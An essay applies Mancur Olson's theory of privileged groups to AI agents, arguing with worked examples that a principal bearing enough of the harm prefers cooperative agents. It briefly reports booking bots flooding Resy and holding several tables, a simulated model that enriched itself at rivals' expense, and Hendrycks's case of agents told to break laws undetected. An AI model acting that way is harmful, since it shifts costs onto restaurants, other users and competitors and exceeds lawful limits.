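# When large principals prefer cooperative AI agents because they bear the harm of aggressive ones

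## Why would principals choose aggressive AI agents, and how could size change that?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as searching, buying, booking, negotiating or writing code with little supervision. The person, firm or government it acts for is its *principal*. Principals choose how their agents behave, through instructions or by picking one product over another, including how hard the agents push when pushing harms other people. If every principal picks the pushiest agent, all of them may end up worse off. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The economist Mancur Olson, who set out the standard theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), also described an exception in which one member of a group has so much at stake that it serves the common interest for its own sake. A large enough principal might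 do the same when choosing its AI agents.

### Who gains and who pays

Restaurant bookings show the problem on a small scale. In late November 2026 Meta launched its assistant Muse in Britain, where it can book tables and shop for users who give it access to their email. American restaurants had already dealt with such agents. The booking platform Resy banned bots because they can refresh a page thousands of times and take every free table, according to Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026), a Hungarian report that relays The Guardian. One Israeli investor asked an agent to find him a table at a popular Manhattan steakhouse. The agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour, according to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, and Resy blocked his account, which he discovered when he tried to book a meal with his parents.

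An agent could go further and hold tables at four restaurants for the same hour, letting its user decide on the night. People already do this by hand. Fernando Moya, a Madrid restaurateur, checked his bookings one weekend and found more than 20 tables whose bookers also held tables elsewhere, some at as many as four restaurants. El Español's *Fernando, el hostelero que 'pilla' a los que hacen 4 reservas* (2026) reports his case and cites an estimate from the booking platform TheFork that no-shows cost restaurants between 5 and 20 per cent of their turnover. An agent would make this almost effortless, but it is unclear how often agents do it. Restaurateurs in ynet's report complain of automated bookings that fall through, or that list five guests when two turn up, and a restaurant interviewed on Resy's website found single bot accounts with several reservations in one week. These are anecdotes,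 so the agent that books four tables is best taken as an illustration.

The user of such an agent gains a free choice at the last minute. The restaurants lose income from empty tables, and other diners lose an evening out because the restaurants looked fully booked. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the one who chose *external*. An *aggressive agent* is set to take gains for its principal even when the total harm to everyone exceeds the gain. A *cooperative agent* is set to forgo such gains. Here *g* is what one aggressive agent gains for its principal, and *h* is the total harm it causes, including any that falls on the principal. Aggression is a problem when *h* is larger than *g*.

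*CEO Arena* (2026) illustrates both quantities with a simulated market in which AI models ran competing companies. It compared each model's results with those of a simple rule-based manager in the same position. The model Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did (*g*), while the market as a whole, including Sol, ended about $90,000 lower on average. Sol's rivals must therefore have lost about $221,000 between them (*h*). But there were only three runs per model, the market loss appeared in two of Sol's three, and another model, Astra, raised both its own result and the market's. Nobody had told Sol to be aggressive. The experiment shows that private gain and collective loss can occur together, but not that they usually do.

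In a made-up example, having an agent hold four tables is worth €10 to a diner and does €60 of damage, which restaurants recover by charging all 10,000 diners in the city slightly more. The diner pays only 0.6 cents of that, so an aggressive agent leaves her €9.99 better off than a cooperative one would. This holds however many other diners do the same, because their agents add the same amount to her bill whichever kind she uses. An aggressive agent is therefore her *dominant choice*, the one that leaves her best off whatever the others choose. But when all 10,000 diners reason this way, each gains €10 and pays €60 (10,000 times 0.6 cents). Everyone is €50 worse off than if all had used cooperative agents, yet no diner can improve her own position by switching alone.

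She would change her mind if she *internalized* the harm, meaning that she bore it herself and so counted it when choosing. Restaurants can force this with a deposit. In Spain, 21 per cent of venues now ask for a card guarantee, twice the share in 2023, according to TheFork figures in Libertad Digital's *Cómo están consiguiendo los restaurantes frenar las reservas fantasma* (2026). The article credits such measures with cutting the no-show rate to 3.3 per cent. But someone has to set and collect deposits, and many shared resources have no one to do that.

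### Why competition drives out cooperative agents

Dominance already gives principals a reason to choose aggressive agents, and competition adds another. Users see who gets the tables and copy that person's set-up. A firm whose agents hold back earns less than its rivals and eventually changes its agents or loses its market. Some principals may start with cooperative agents out of decency or habit, but on this argument they soon switch.

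Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated users copying one another in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their motivating example is an online service with a shared usage limit, which slows down for everyone if too many AI assistants use it heavily. They asked three commercial language models to write strategies for three simple games of this type, under either a selfish or a collective instruction, and then let 512 simulated users imitate higher-scoring peers over 2,000 generations. When users played in groups of 64, those with the collective instruction fell to between 9 and 19 per cent of the population, depending on the game. Total welfare fell to between 4 and 23 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result and 100 is the best.

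Groups of four did much better, with welfare between 57 and 91 per cent, and cooperation held up fairly well in two of the three games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to group selection, a different mechanism from the effect of size: by luck, some small groups contain only cooperators, and these groups do so well that outsiders copy them. The payoffs in their public-goods game support this explanation. A player who withholds a contribution keeps 1 unit but deprives the group of 2. All the players are the same size, so in a group of four each bears only half a unit of that loss and still gains by withholding.

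The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks points out that natural selection can operate outside biology, wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies adapt agents to their own purposes and copy the ones that work. Suppose most companies tell their agents not to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the others can, and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it. This usually makes no difference, but when breaking the law is profitable, those agents outperform the others, so the company grows and its competitors imitate it. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build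 altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

There is something right about this. An extra option cannot hurt the party that holds it, provided that nobody else reacts to its having the option and that using it costs less than it brings in. Both provisos matter. Hendrycks himself writes the one about cost into his example, where a version of the looser rule permits a breach if the fines do not exceed the profits. A principal that bore much of the harm from its own agents would be in the same position as one facing a heavy fine, and the extra option would be worth nothing to it. He does imagine a world in which a single developer supplies nearly everyone, but he thinks it highly improbable, and the happy ending there depends on trustworthy researchers rather than on the developer's own losses. (His larger conclusion, that AI systems will come to spread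 at the expense of humans in general, needs further premises about how much control people hand over.)

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) starts from the proviso about other people's reactions. In its model, randomly matched people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each person chooses to act through either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish and care only about their earnings. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for itself, enough to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate back. Everyone can see which AI the other person uses, but not whether that person is selfish or a conditional cooperator.

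At first the constraint helps, because a conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that it will cooperate, and so cooperates too. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, cooperation without AI requires conditional cooperators to make up at least half the population, while with moral AI it can begin once they exceed a sixth.

But selfish people can see the constraint too, and they defect against it. The illustration gives payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If 40 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formulas have 70 per cent of those cooperators choosing moral AI. These users get 1.2 on average, while selfish people get 2.12. The users accept this because they value the cooperation they receive, but the model assumes that the dispositions of people with higher payoffs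 become more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore grow rarer, which makes committing to cooperate less attractive. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating" for this reason. By the time conditional cooperators' share of the population has fallen to a sixth, nobody chooses moral AI.

They reach a conclusion close to Hendrycks's by what they describe as almost the reverse logic. The constraint is valuable to its users, and it fails because its success favours the people who exploit it. The result still holds when people only sometimes see which AI they face, as long as they see it often enough. It also holds when the constraint occasionally fails. It is less secure when people may refuse to deal with each other. In that case, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts moral AI and turns away anyone who has not, and both kinds of people earn the same. In other possible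 outcomes, the selfish still earn more.

Ao and Wu model the population as a continuum, a "unit mass" of individuals each too small for a single choice to affect the whole. This assumption deserves more attention than they give it, because it means that a defector always defects against someone else. If one firm ran most of the agents, its defecting agents would often meet its own cooperating ones. In each such meeting, the firm would gain 2 through the defector and lose 3 through the cooperator, a net loss of 1.

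### The exception for large principals

The case for aggression assumes that the principal bears almost none of *h*, which may not be true of a large principal. In the restaurant example, if one concierge company ran the agents for half the city's diners and paid their bills, each aggressive agent would still gain it €10 and do €60 of damage, but €30 of that damage would return to the company through higher prices. The company would do better with cooperative agents whatever the other diners chose, so cooperation would be its dominant choice even without a deposit, a regulator or goodwill. The switch comes when the principal's share of the harm exceeds *g* divided by *h*, here one sixth. Olson's reasoning about shared benefits has the same form. According to the summary in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the incentive to contribute is greatest when the benefit a member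 receives exceeds that member's cost of contributing, and each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI agents, although a forum post or a paper on vehicle fleets may well contain it. The argument is an inference from Olson's theory, and evidence for that theory in other fields does not necessarily apply to AI agents.

Several writers have come close to the argument from size. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the literature on collective action and AI, focusing mostly on races between developers. In his summary of that review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) notes that it matters whether a problem depends on the effort of a single actor or of many. He lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organization as remedies, but not a large party restraining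 itself for its own benefit. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, when in reality one company may own many of them and they may act in concert. They recommend models with a level for organizations above the level for individual agents, as the argument from size requires.

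Computer scientists have known the underlying economics for decades. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes software agents that ship cargo across a network and overuse a shared link because each agent's extra traffic raises costs for the others. The paper's remedy is to give ownership of the link to a decision maker with the right incentives, which requires a designer who can assign ownership. A principal that already bears most of the harm from the congestion it causes has an incentive to limit that congestion even without such a designer.

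## What did Olson mean by a privileged group, and does group size matter in itself?

In the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argues that large groups usually will not act together on a common interest, although many social scientists at the time assumed they would. He also works out when a single member will provide a *collective good*, which reaches everyone in a group once it reaches anyone, no matter who provided it. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in the industry it protects. Similarly, restaurants with tables available, or a booking site that is not overloaded, are collective goods for diners.

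The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already described the position of the diner with the aggressive agent. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, he says that the one person who breaks a general restraint gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. Someone who makes up much of the community may lose more than he gains, and Olson's rule shows how large his share must be for that to happen.

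### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson's example is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that their property is worth €100 million in total. One landowner holds 30 per cent of it, and nobody else holds more than 10 per cent. A rebate of 1 per cent of the property's value would bring the group €1 million, and the lobbying would cost €200,000.

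The landowner's share of the rebate is €300,000, so she would rather pay for all the lobbying herself than go without. An owner with 10 per cent would receive €100,000 and would not pay €200,000 for it. In general, let *V* be the total gain to the group, *C* the total cost and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member comes out ahead by paying alone if *FV* > *C*, or equivalently if *F* > *C*/*V*. Olson's rule is that someone will presumably provide the good if this condition holds for at least one member. It holds for the landowner because her *F* is 0.3 and *C*/*V* is 0.2.

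The rule applies to an AI agent's restraint if *C* is the gain the principal gives up and *V* is the total harm avoided. *F* is then the share of that harm the principal would have borne, and the rule becomes the condition from the restaurant example, that this share is greater than *g*/*h*.

The landowner would pay nothing if another owner had already bought the rebate, so paying is not her dominant choice. But the concierge company's choice does not depend on the others in this way, because each aggressive agent adds its own damage to the company's losses. Olson's rule gives the condition under which a member would act alone if nobody else did. To conclude that restraint is the best choice whatever the others do, we must also assume that the damage simply adds up.

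### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain by providing the good alone. The property owners are a privileged group because of the landowner, and they can get their rebate without organizing or making an agreement.

Even so, a privileged group can fail. Suppose there were two landowners with 30 per cent each. Either would gain by paying for the lobbying, but each would gain more if the other paid, and both might hold out. Olson admits this possibility in a footnote and thinks it unlikely that the members would go on making the same mistake permanently. That seems fair where waiting is cheap and everyone can see who has paid, though a delay of some years could still be costly. (Experimenters have since created privileged groups in the laboratory to see whether the favoured member does pay.)

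In an *intermediate* group, no member would provide the good alone, but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others are contributing. Olson reasons that if one member stops paying, the cost to each of the others rises noticeably, so they may stop too, and the good may disappear. The first member can foresee this and may therefore keep paying, but Olson regards the outcome as indeterminate. He thinks such a group can succeed only with some coordination, even if it is just a tacit understanding. In David Hume's example of two neighbours draining a shared meadow, which Olson quotes, each neighbour likewise knows that if he fails to do his part, the other will abandon the project.

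A *latent* group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. Since nobody reacts when a member stops contributing, Olson argues that a self-interested member will not contribute, even if everyone agrees about the goal. He points out that no major modern state has supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the obvious value of law and order. Latent groups act only when there are *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what each individual does. Examples include taxes enforced by law and the card guarantees that Spanish restaurants now demand.

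A large group may also contain a smaller one whose members would all gain by providing the good together, even if no one else contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this subgroup then has a collective action problem of its own. Its members may also resent the free riders, but they cannot punish them by withdrawing the good without losing it themselves.

The three types matter for AI agents because they call for different remedies. A latent group of principals needs a regulator or a deposit scheme. An intermediate group might manage with an informal understanding if the principals can see how each other's agents behave. A privileged group needs none of these, at least for the harms that meet Olson's condition.

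### Why the good falls short, and who pays for it

So far the rebate has been all or nothing. Olson also asks how much of a good the group will get when the amount can vary. Suppose the owners can lobby for a larger rebate, but each further half per cent eventually becomes harder to win. The amounts in the table are in thousands of euros, and the costs are again made up.

| Rebate | Gain to all owners | Gain to the landowner | Cost of lobbying | Landowner's gain if she pays | Net gain to all owners |
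|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| 1.0% | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 450 | 400 | 50 | 1,100 |
| 2.0% | 2,000 | 600 | 800 | −200 | 1,200 |
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 750 | 1,400 | −650 | 1,100 |

The owners together would do best with a rebate of 2 per cent. The landowner stops at 1 per cent, because the next half per cent would cost her €200,000 and bring her only €150,000. No other owner pays for that step either, since one with 10 per cent would get just €50,000 from it. Olson concludes that provision stops once the member with the largest *F* has as much of the good as they are willing to pay for. The group therefore gets less of the good than would be best for it, and the shortfall is larger when that member's *F* is smaller.

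The same thing would happen with AI agents. Suppose the concierge company that bears half the harm from its agents could gain €40 from a new tactic that does €60 of damage. It would bear only €30 of that damage, so it would use the tactic, even though everyone together would lose €20.

Olson notes that sharing the cost of each further step in the same proportions as its benefit would remove the shortfall. If the landowner paid 30 per cent of every step, she would pay €120,000 towards the step from 1.5 to 2 per cent and gain €150,000 from it. Every other owner would also gain from that step, and none would want to go beyond it. But this requires an agreement among all the owners, and a privileged group was attractive because it could do without one.

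Olson's second result is that the largest member of a group tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The landowner receives 30 per cent of the benefit but pays the entire cost. After paying, she is €100,000 better off, the same gain as an owner with a third of her property who paid nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He uses the word for any mismatch between what people pay and what they receive, and says he intends no moral judgement.

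Olson doubts that the landowner can pressure the others into contributing. Her only threat is to lobby less, and since she has the most to gain from the rebate, carrying it out would hurt her more than anyone else. She also has less to gain from bargaining than a small owner does, because a small owner who gave in could add little, while she could add a lot.

Olson expects the largest member to carry not quite the whole burden, because of what economists call income effects. Having spent €200,000, the landowner will value her remaining money more highly. The others have become richer at no cost to themselves and may be willing to buy a little more of the good.

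### Do large countries carry more than their share of an alliance?

Military alliances offer a test of the second result, because forces that deter a common enemy protect every member. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagine an alliance between two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If there are no income effects, Big Atlantis still buys as much defence as it would alone. Little Atlantis gets more defence for free than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none.

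Their argument with income effects is subtler. Suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the national income of Little Atlantis, is otherwise identical, and spends exactly twice as much on defence. This split will not last, because an additional unit of defence costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. If Little Atlantis is content with the present amount, Big Atlantis wants more, and if Big Atlantis is content, Little Atlantis wants to cut back. Either way, Big Atlantis ends up spending a larger percentage of its income than Little Atlantis does.

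Olson and Zeckhauser checked this prediction against data for 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States had the largest national product, $569 billion, and spent 9 per cent of it on defence. Luxembourg had the smallest, about half a billion dollars, and spent 1.7 per cent. They ranked all 14 countries by national product and by the percentage spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a test for a positive relationship only. The result held when they controlled for income per person, so it does not merely reflect larger members being richer per person.

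With so few countries, however, a single one can change the correlation substantially. Recalculating it from their table without the United States gives 0.36, which is too low to be significant. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal ranked thirteenth in national product and second in its defence burden, and it was using troops against an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Angola as an example of a purely national benefit, which gives a small country a reason to spend that is unrelated to its allies. They could fairly discount Portugal for that reason, but the United States also kept forces for its own purposes, and a critic could discount those too.

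Their theory has other exceptions. A country close to the enemy may value defence more than its size would suggest. In an all-out war, a country may want so much more defence than it has that it does not cut its own effort when its allies increase theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilizing. The theory also extends beyond military alliances, and they support it with data from the United Nations.

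Later research found the same relationship between economic size and defence burdens in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and on balance in the Rio Pact of American states, but not in the Arab pact. Economists now also treat defence spending as producing several benefits, some for the country that pays and some for all its allies, in a mix that changes with weapons and strategy. On the whole the evidence supports Olson's claim that large members carry more than their share, but size is only one influence on what a country spends. Alliance members were also contributing to a common defence, which is quite different from holding back agents that earn money for their principals.

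### Does a larger group do worse?

Olson says that a group's size does not by itself determine whether it obtains a good, and that unequal groups are more likely to obtain one than equal groups of the same size. His theory is often summed up, too simply, as the claim that small groups succeed and large ones fail. In the property example, with the total value still €100 million and the cost of a 1 per cent rebate still €200,000, ten equal owners would each have an *F* of 10 per cent, and none would pay for the lobbying. If there were a thousand owners and one of them had 30 per cent, that owner would pay, so the larger group would get the rebate because its property is unequally divided. Likewise, a market with thousands of principals may still contain one with enough at stake to restrain its own AI agents.

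Yet he also makes the stronger claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He gives three reasons. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to act by themselves, and the group becomes harder to organize. The third reason is plausible, but it does not apply to a privileged group, which needs no organization. The first two depend on something that Olson's fraction does not show.

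Suppose a street lamp costs €40 and is worth €50 to each household on the street, however many others use it. With two households, *V* is €100, *C*/*V* is 0.4 and each household's *F* is 0.5. With 20 households, *F* falls to 0.05, but *V* rises to €1,000 and *C*/*V* falls to 0.04. *F* exceeds *C*/*V* in both cases because the lamp's value to each household doesn't fall as more neighbours arrive. Suppose instead that the street can get a €100 grant, which costs €40 to apply for and is divided equally among the households. With two households, each receives €50, so either would gain by applying. With 20, each receives €5, so none would apply.

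Economists call the grant *rival*, because what one household takes is lost to the others, and the lamp *non-rival*. A new member always lowers *F*. If the good is non-rival, the new member also raises *V*, and each member's own stake, which is the product of the two, stays the same. Olson recognizes this distinction when he contrasts lobbying groups, which usually welcome new members, with firms that restrict output to raise prices and therefore lose sales to any newcomer. In a footnote he describes the street-lamp case, a cheap good whose cost stays constant while millions join the group. He calls it logically conceivable but empirically trivial, because he assumes that the goods large groups want cost far more than any one member's benefit. He adds that the amount provided would be absurdly small, since the original provider has no reason to buy more as the number of beneficiaries grows.

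The second point is a good one. Twenty households would like brighter lighting than two would, but they still get one lamp, so the shortfall grows with the group even though the amount provided does not fall. The claim about cost is weaker, because it is a guess about which goods large groups want and will hold for only some goods.

John Chamberlin (1974) went further and argued that a larger group will often provide more of a non-rival good. When a new contributor joins, the original members get some of the good for free, so each of them cuts back. But they are also better off than before and usually spend part of that gain on having more of the good. The total rises if their combined cuts are smaller than the newcomer's contribution. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) argued instead from people's unequal interests and resources. If a good costs the same for any number of people, a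 larger group is more likely to include someone who would pay for it alone, and so is more likely to be privileged. For example, if one person in a thousand would pay, a group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

By the end of the century, most of Olson's critics accepted that he was right about rival goods and possibly wrong about non-rival ones. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenged his claim even for rival goods. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, such as a government budget. Each member decides how much effort to contribute, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort across all groups. The prize may be rival, non-rival or a mixture.

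The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a person gives more of it. Esteban and Ray measure this by an elasticity, α, the percentage by which the burden of one more hour rises when the hours already given rise by 1 per cent. If every hour is equally burdensome, α is 0. If the burden of an hour rises in proportion to the hours given, so that the tenth hour is ten times as burdensome as the first, α is 1, and the total burden grows with the square of the hours.

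If the prize is entirely rival, doubling a group's size halves each member's reward. If we ignore, for now, any change in the odds or in what the other groups do, members halve their effort when α is 1, so the group's total stays the same. When α is 2, each further cut in effort saves people less, so they reduce effort by only 29 per cent and the group's total rises by about 41 per cent. When α is 0.5, each member's effort falls to a quarter of its previous level and the group's total halves.

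Esteban and Ray prove that this pattern still holds when the other groups respond. If α is above 1, a larger group is more likely to win even a completely rival prize. For mixed prizes, let θ be the fraction of a member's reward that comes from the non-rival part. A larger group is then more likely to win if α is at least 1 − θ. Growth helps to meet this condition because each member's share of the rival part shrinks, while the non-rival part does not. Suppose winning gives each member a non-rival benefit worth €10 and the group €990 to divide. In a group of 11, each member's share of the money is €90 and θ is 0.1. In a group of 99, each share is €10 and θ is 0.5. If α is 0.5, growth beyond 99 members improves the group's chances.

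In their account, larger groups are generally at a disadvantage only if the cost of effort does not rise at all, or if the prize is completely rival and α is below 1. They consider rising costs the normal case, especially when people contribute time, since there are only 24 hours in a day. Wealthy groups that can give money instead may face nearly constant costs, which would explain why lobbies for tariffs or tax cuts are often small.

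This is a serious correction to Olson, but it has limits. Even when a larger group is more likely to win, Esteban and Ray show that its members do worse on average if the prize is completely rival, because the smaller shares outweigh the savings in effort. Their model also assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden. If taking part requires a minimum effort, such as travelling to a meeting, then a rival prize divided among enough people will not be worth the trip to any of them, and Olson's conclusion holds again. In other models, provision eventually falls as the group grows if the good is even slightly rival.

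Rising costs probably offer little help to principals who are choosing between aggressive and cooperative agents. If each cooperative agent gives up about the same gain, the hundredth costs its principal no more than the first. Esteban and Ray also find large groups at a disadvantage in this situation, though the parallel is loose because their groups compete with one another and the principals here do not. Whether the harm is rival matters more. The €60 of damage from holding four tables is a fixed sum that all the city's diners split, so if the number of diners doubles, each has half as much reason to restrain her agent. But if an agent crashes the booking site for an evening, each diner loses that evening however many others there are. If the evening is worth more to her than the €10 she would gain from an aggressive agent, she will want a cooperative one in a city of any size.

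## How large must a principal be before a cooperative agent pays for itself?

Under Olson's rule, a principal does better with a cooperative agent when its share of the harm from an aggressive one exceeds *g*/*h*, where *g* is the private gain from aggression and *h* is the total harm. An example with 100 agents shows how large that share must be and how much of the problem one large principal removes by acting alone.

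### The threshold share

Suppose several companies are the principals of 100 AI agents between them, all using the same booking site. Each aggressive agent floods the site with requests, which earns its company an extra €2 a day (*g*) but slows the site for everyone, at a total cost of €10 a day (*h*). These figures are made up and exclude the companies' ordinary earnings, so the total is zero if every agent is cooperative.

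A company's *deployment share* is the fraction of all agents that it runs. Its *exposure share* is the fraction of the harm from one of its aggressive agents that the company bears. The two are equal on this site because the slowdown costs every agent the same 10 cents. The harm is also additive, so the hundredth aggressive agent does as much damage as the first. Neither assumption always holds, and later examples drop them.

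Take a company that runs 30 of the agents. Each one it makes aggressive brings in €2 and costs it €3, which is 30 per cent of €10, so it loses €1 by the choice. Other companies' aggressive agents also cost it €3 each, but it pays that whichever kind of agent it runs itself. In symbols, let *s* be the company's exposure share, *a* the number of aggressive agents it runs and *m* the number that everyone else runs. Its payoff is

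*ag* − *sh*(*m* + *a*) = *a*(*g* − *sh*) − *shm*.

The company controls only *a*. If *sh* is greater than *g*, its payoff is highest when *a* is zero, no matter how large *m* is. A cooperative agent is therefore the dominant choice for any principal whose exposure share is greater than *g*/*h*, the *threshold share*. Here the threshold share is 2/10, or 20 per cent.

With four equal companies, each runs 25 agents and bears €2.50 of the damage from each aggressive one, so all four choose cooperative agents and there is no harm. With five, each bears exactly €2, which equals its gain from an aggressive agent, so it is indifferent. With six companies dividing the same agents on the same site, each bears about €1.67 against the same €2 gain, so it makes 33 cents on every aggressive agent and chooses aggression. Together, the six gain €200 a day and suffer €1,000 of harm, a net loss of €800.

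Ordinary markets have a similar threshold. Olson works out when a firm will hold back its own output to keep up the price for its whole industry, supposing that production costs nothing and that the other firms do not react. The answer is that its share of the industry's sales must exceed the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the elasticity is a quarter, so that a 1 per cent cut in total output raises the price by 4 per cent. A firm with 40 per cent of sales can bring this about by cutting its own output by 2.5 per cent, and its revenue rises. A firm with 10 per cent would have to cut its output by 10 per cent, and its revenue would fall. (Customers pay for this kind of restraint, of course, so it is hardly a model of good behaviour.)

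### One large company among smaller ones

Now suppose the six companies differ in size. One runs 40 agents, two run 15 each and three run 10 each. Only the largest is above the threshold, so it is the only one that chooses cooperative agents. The amounts in the table are in euros per day.

| Company | Payoff if all are aggressive | Payoff if only the largest restrains its agents | Payoff per agent, before and after |
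|---|---|---|---|
| 40 agents | −320 | −240 | −8, −6 |
| 15 agents (each of two) | −120 | −60 | −8, −4 |
| 10 agents (each of three) | −80 | −40 | −8, −4 |
| All six together | −800 | −480 | −8, −4.80 |

Six unequal companies lose €480 in total, compared with €800 for six equal ones. The remaining loss comes from the 60 agents that are still aggressive, each of which destroys €8 more than it earns. As long as harms are additive, the loss falls by the share of agents deployed by the companies that choose cooperative ones, here 40 per cent.

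The largest company bears the whole cost of cooperation. It gives up €80 a day in gains and avoids €160 of harm, so it comes out €80 ahead, or €2 per agent. Its smaller rivals give up nothing and come out €4 per agent ahead. This is Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small. The cooperative company gains the least per agent, which could matter if its rivals use their extra money to grow.

Like Olson's landowner, the largest company cannot make the others use cooperative agents by threatening to stop using them itself, because it would lose more than any of them. Making its agents aggressive again would cost it €80 a day, while each company with 15 agents would lose €60 and each with 10 would lose €40.

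### Two medium-sized companies

Each of the two companies with 15 agents bears €1.50 of the damage from an aggressive agent of its own, less than the €2 it gains, so aggression is its dominant choice. Together, however, they have 30 per cent of the exposure, and both would gain if they restrained their agents at the same time. The table shows the daily payoff to either of them, assuming that the largest company restrains its agents and the three smallest do not.

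| | The other is aggressive | The other is cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **This company is aggressive** | −60 | −37.50 |
| **This company is cooperative** | −67.50 | −45 |

If both companies show restraint, each gets −45 instead of −60. If only one does, it gets −67.50 and the other gets −37.50. This is a two-person Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual restraint requires either an enforced agreement or repeated dealings in which each company can respond to the other.

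Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between companies of this size. A defector gains €7.50 for each day before the other company notices, and loses €15 for each day after both return to aggression. If detection takes a week, three and a half days of retaliation cancel the gain. The threat to retaliate is also credible, unlike the largest company's, because a company of this size prefers aggression once the other has defected.

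It is hard for either company to notice when the other stops showing restraint, because each can measure how slow the site is but cannot tell from that whose agents are responsible. If the companies blame each other for a slowdown that has some other cause, they may abandon restraint even though both had kept to it. They are an intermediate group in Olson's sense, and he seems right that the outcome for such a group is indeterminate.

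### The smallest coalition that gains from restraint

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) asked how many people must hold back together before doing so benefits them. He examined choices between two options where each person's result depends on how many others choose each one. He opened with professional hockey players who knew that wearing a helmet was sensible but went without because the others did. They would not have minded a rule that forced everyone to wear one.

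Schelling extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to many players. Everyone has the same dominant choice, and everyone is better off the more of the others make the opposite choice. The number *k* is the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better when they alone restrain themselves than when nobody does.

To find *k* on the booking site, suppose that 100 companies run one agent each. If all the agents are aggressive, each company loses €8 a day. If 20 companies restrain their agents, they give up their gains from aggression and the other 80 agents still cost each company €8, so the 20 are no better off. If 21 companies restrain their agents, each of them loses €7.90, so *k* is 21. The other 79 lose only €5.90 each. A company that left the coalition of 21 would cut its own loss from €7.90 to €6, so a coalition of separate companies needs a contract or a penalty to hold it together.

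A company that runs 21 of the agents needs neither, because it is already a coalition of 21 whose members cannot leave. Schelling similarly remarks that someone who affects others twice as much as an ordinary person, and is affected twice as much, can count as a coalition of two. Both effects have to grow in the same ratio, which corresponds to the assumption that a company's exposure matches its deployment. In a footnote about two blocs of unequal size, he also allows that restraint may be dominant for the larger bloc but not for the smaller.

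When companies differ in size, their combined exposure share determines whether a coalition benefits them. A company with 15 agents and one with 10 together have 25 per cent, and both would gain. Two companies with 10 agents each would together have exactly 20 per cent and break even. Each member's losses and gains from restraint are proportional to its size, so the members always agree on whether restraint is worthwhile, although each would still rather be outside the coalition.

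Once one coalition has committed itself, the remaining principals may be able to form another. On the site with six unequal companies, the largest restrains its agents on its own. The two medium-sized companies could then agree to restrain theirs. After that, the three smallest, with 30 per cent between them, could agree to do the same and improve their payoffs from −10 to zero.

That sequence depends on how the agents are divided among principals. Schelling points out that a coalition can be so large that the people left outside it are too few to gain by cooperating with each other. Suppose one company ran 85 agents and 15 others ran one each. If the 15 all restrained their agents, each would give up €2 a day and save only €1.50. They would therefore keep their agents aggressive, at a total net cost to everyone of €120 a day. This is much less than the €800 when all 100 agents are aggressive,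 but no voluntary agreement among the 15 would remove the remaining cost.

The break-even coalition *k* grows with the population if the harm is rival, meaning that a fixed total is split among the agents. Suppose the site expands to 200 agents. If an aggressive agent still does €10 of damage in total, *k* rises to 40 agents, and a company that runs 30 will choose aggressive ones. If an aggressive agent instead costs every agent 10 cents regardless of the population, *h* rises to €20, *k* stays at 20 agents, and the same company will choose cooperative ones.

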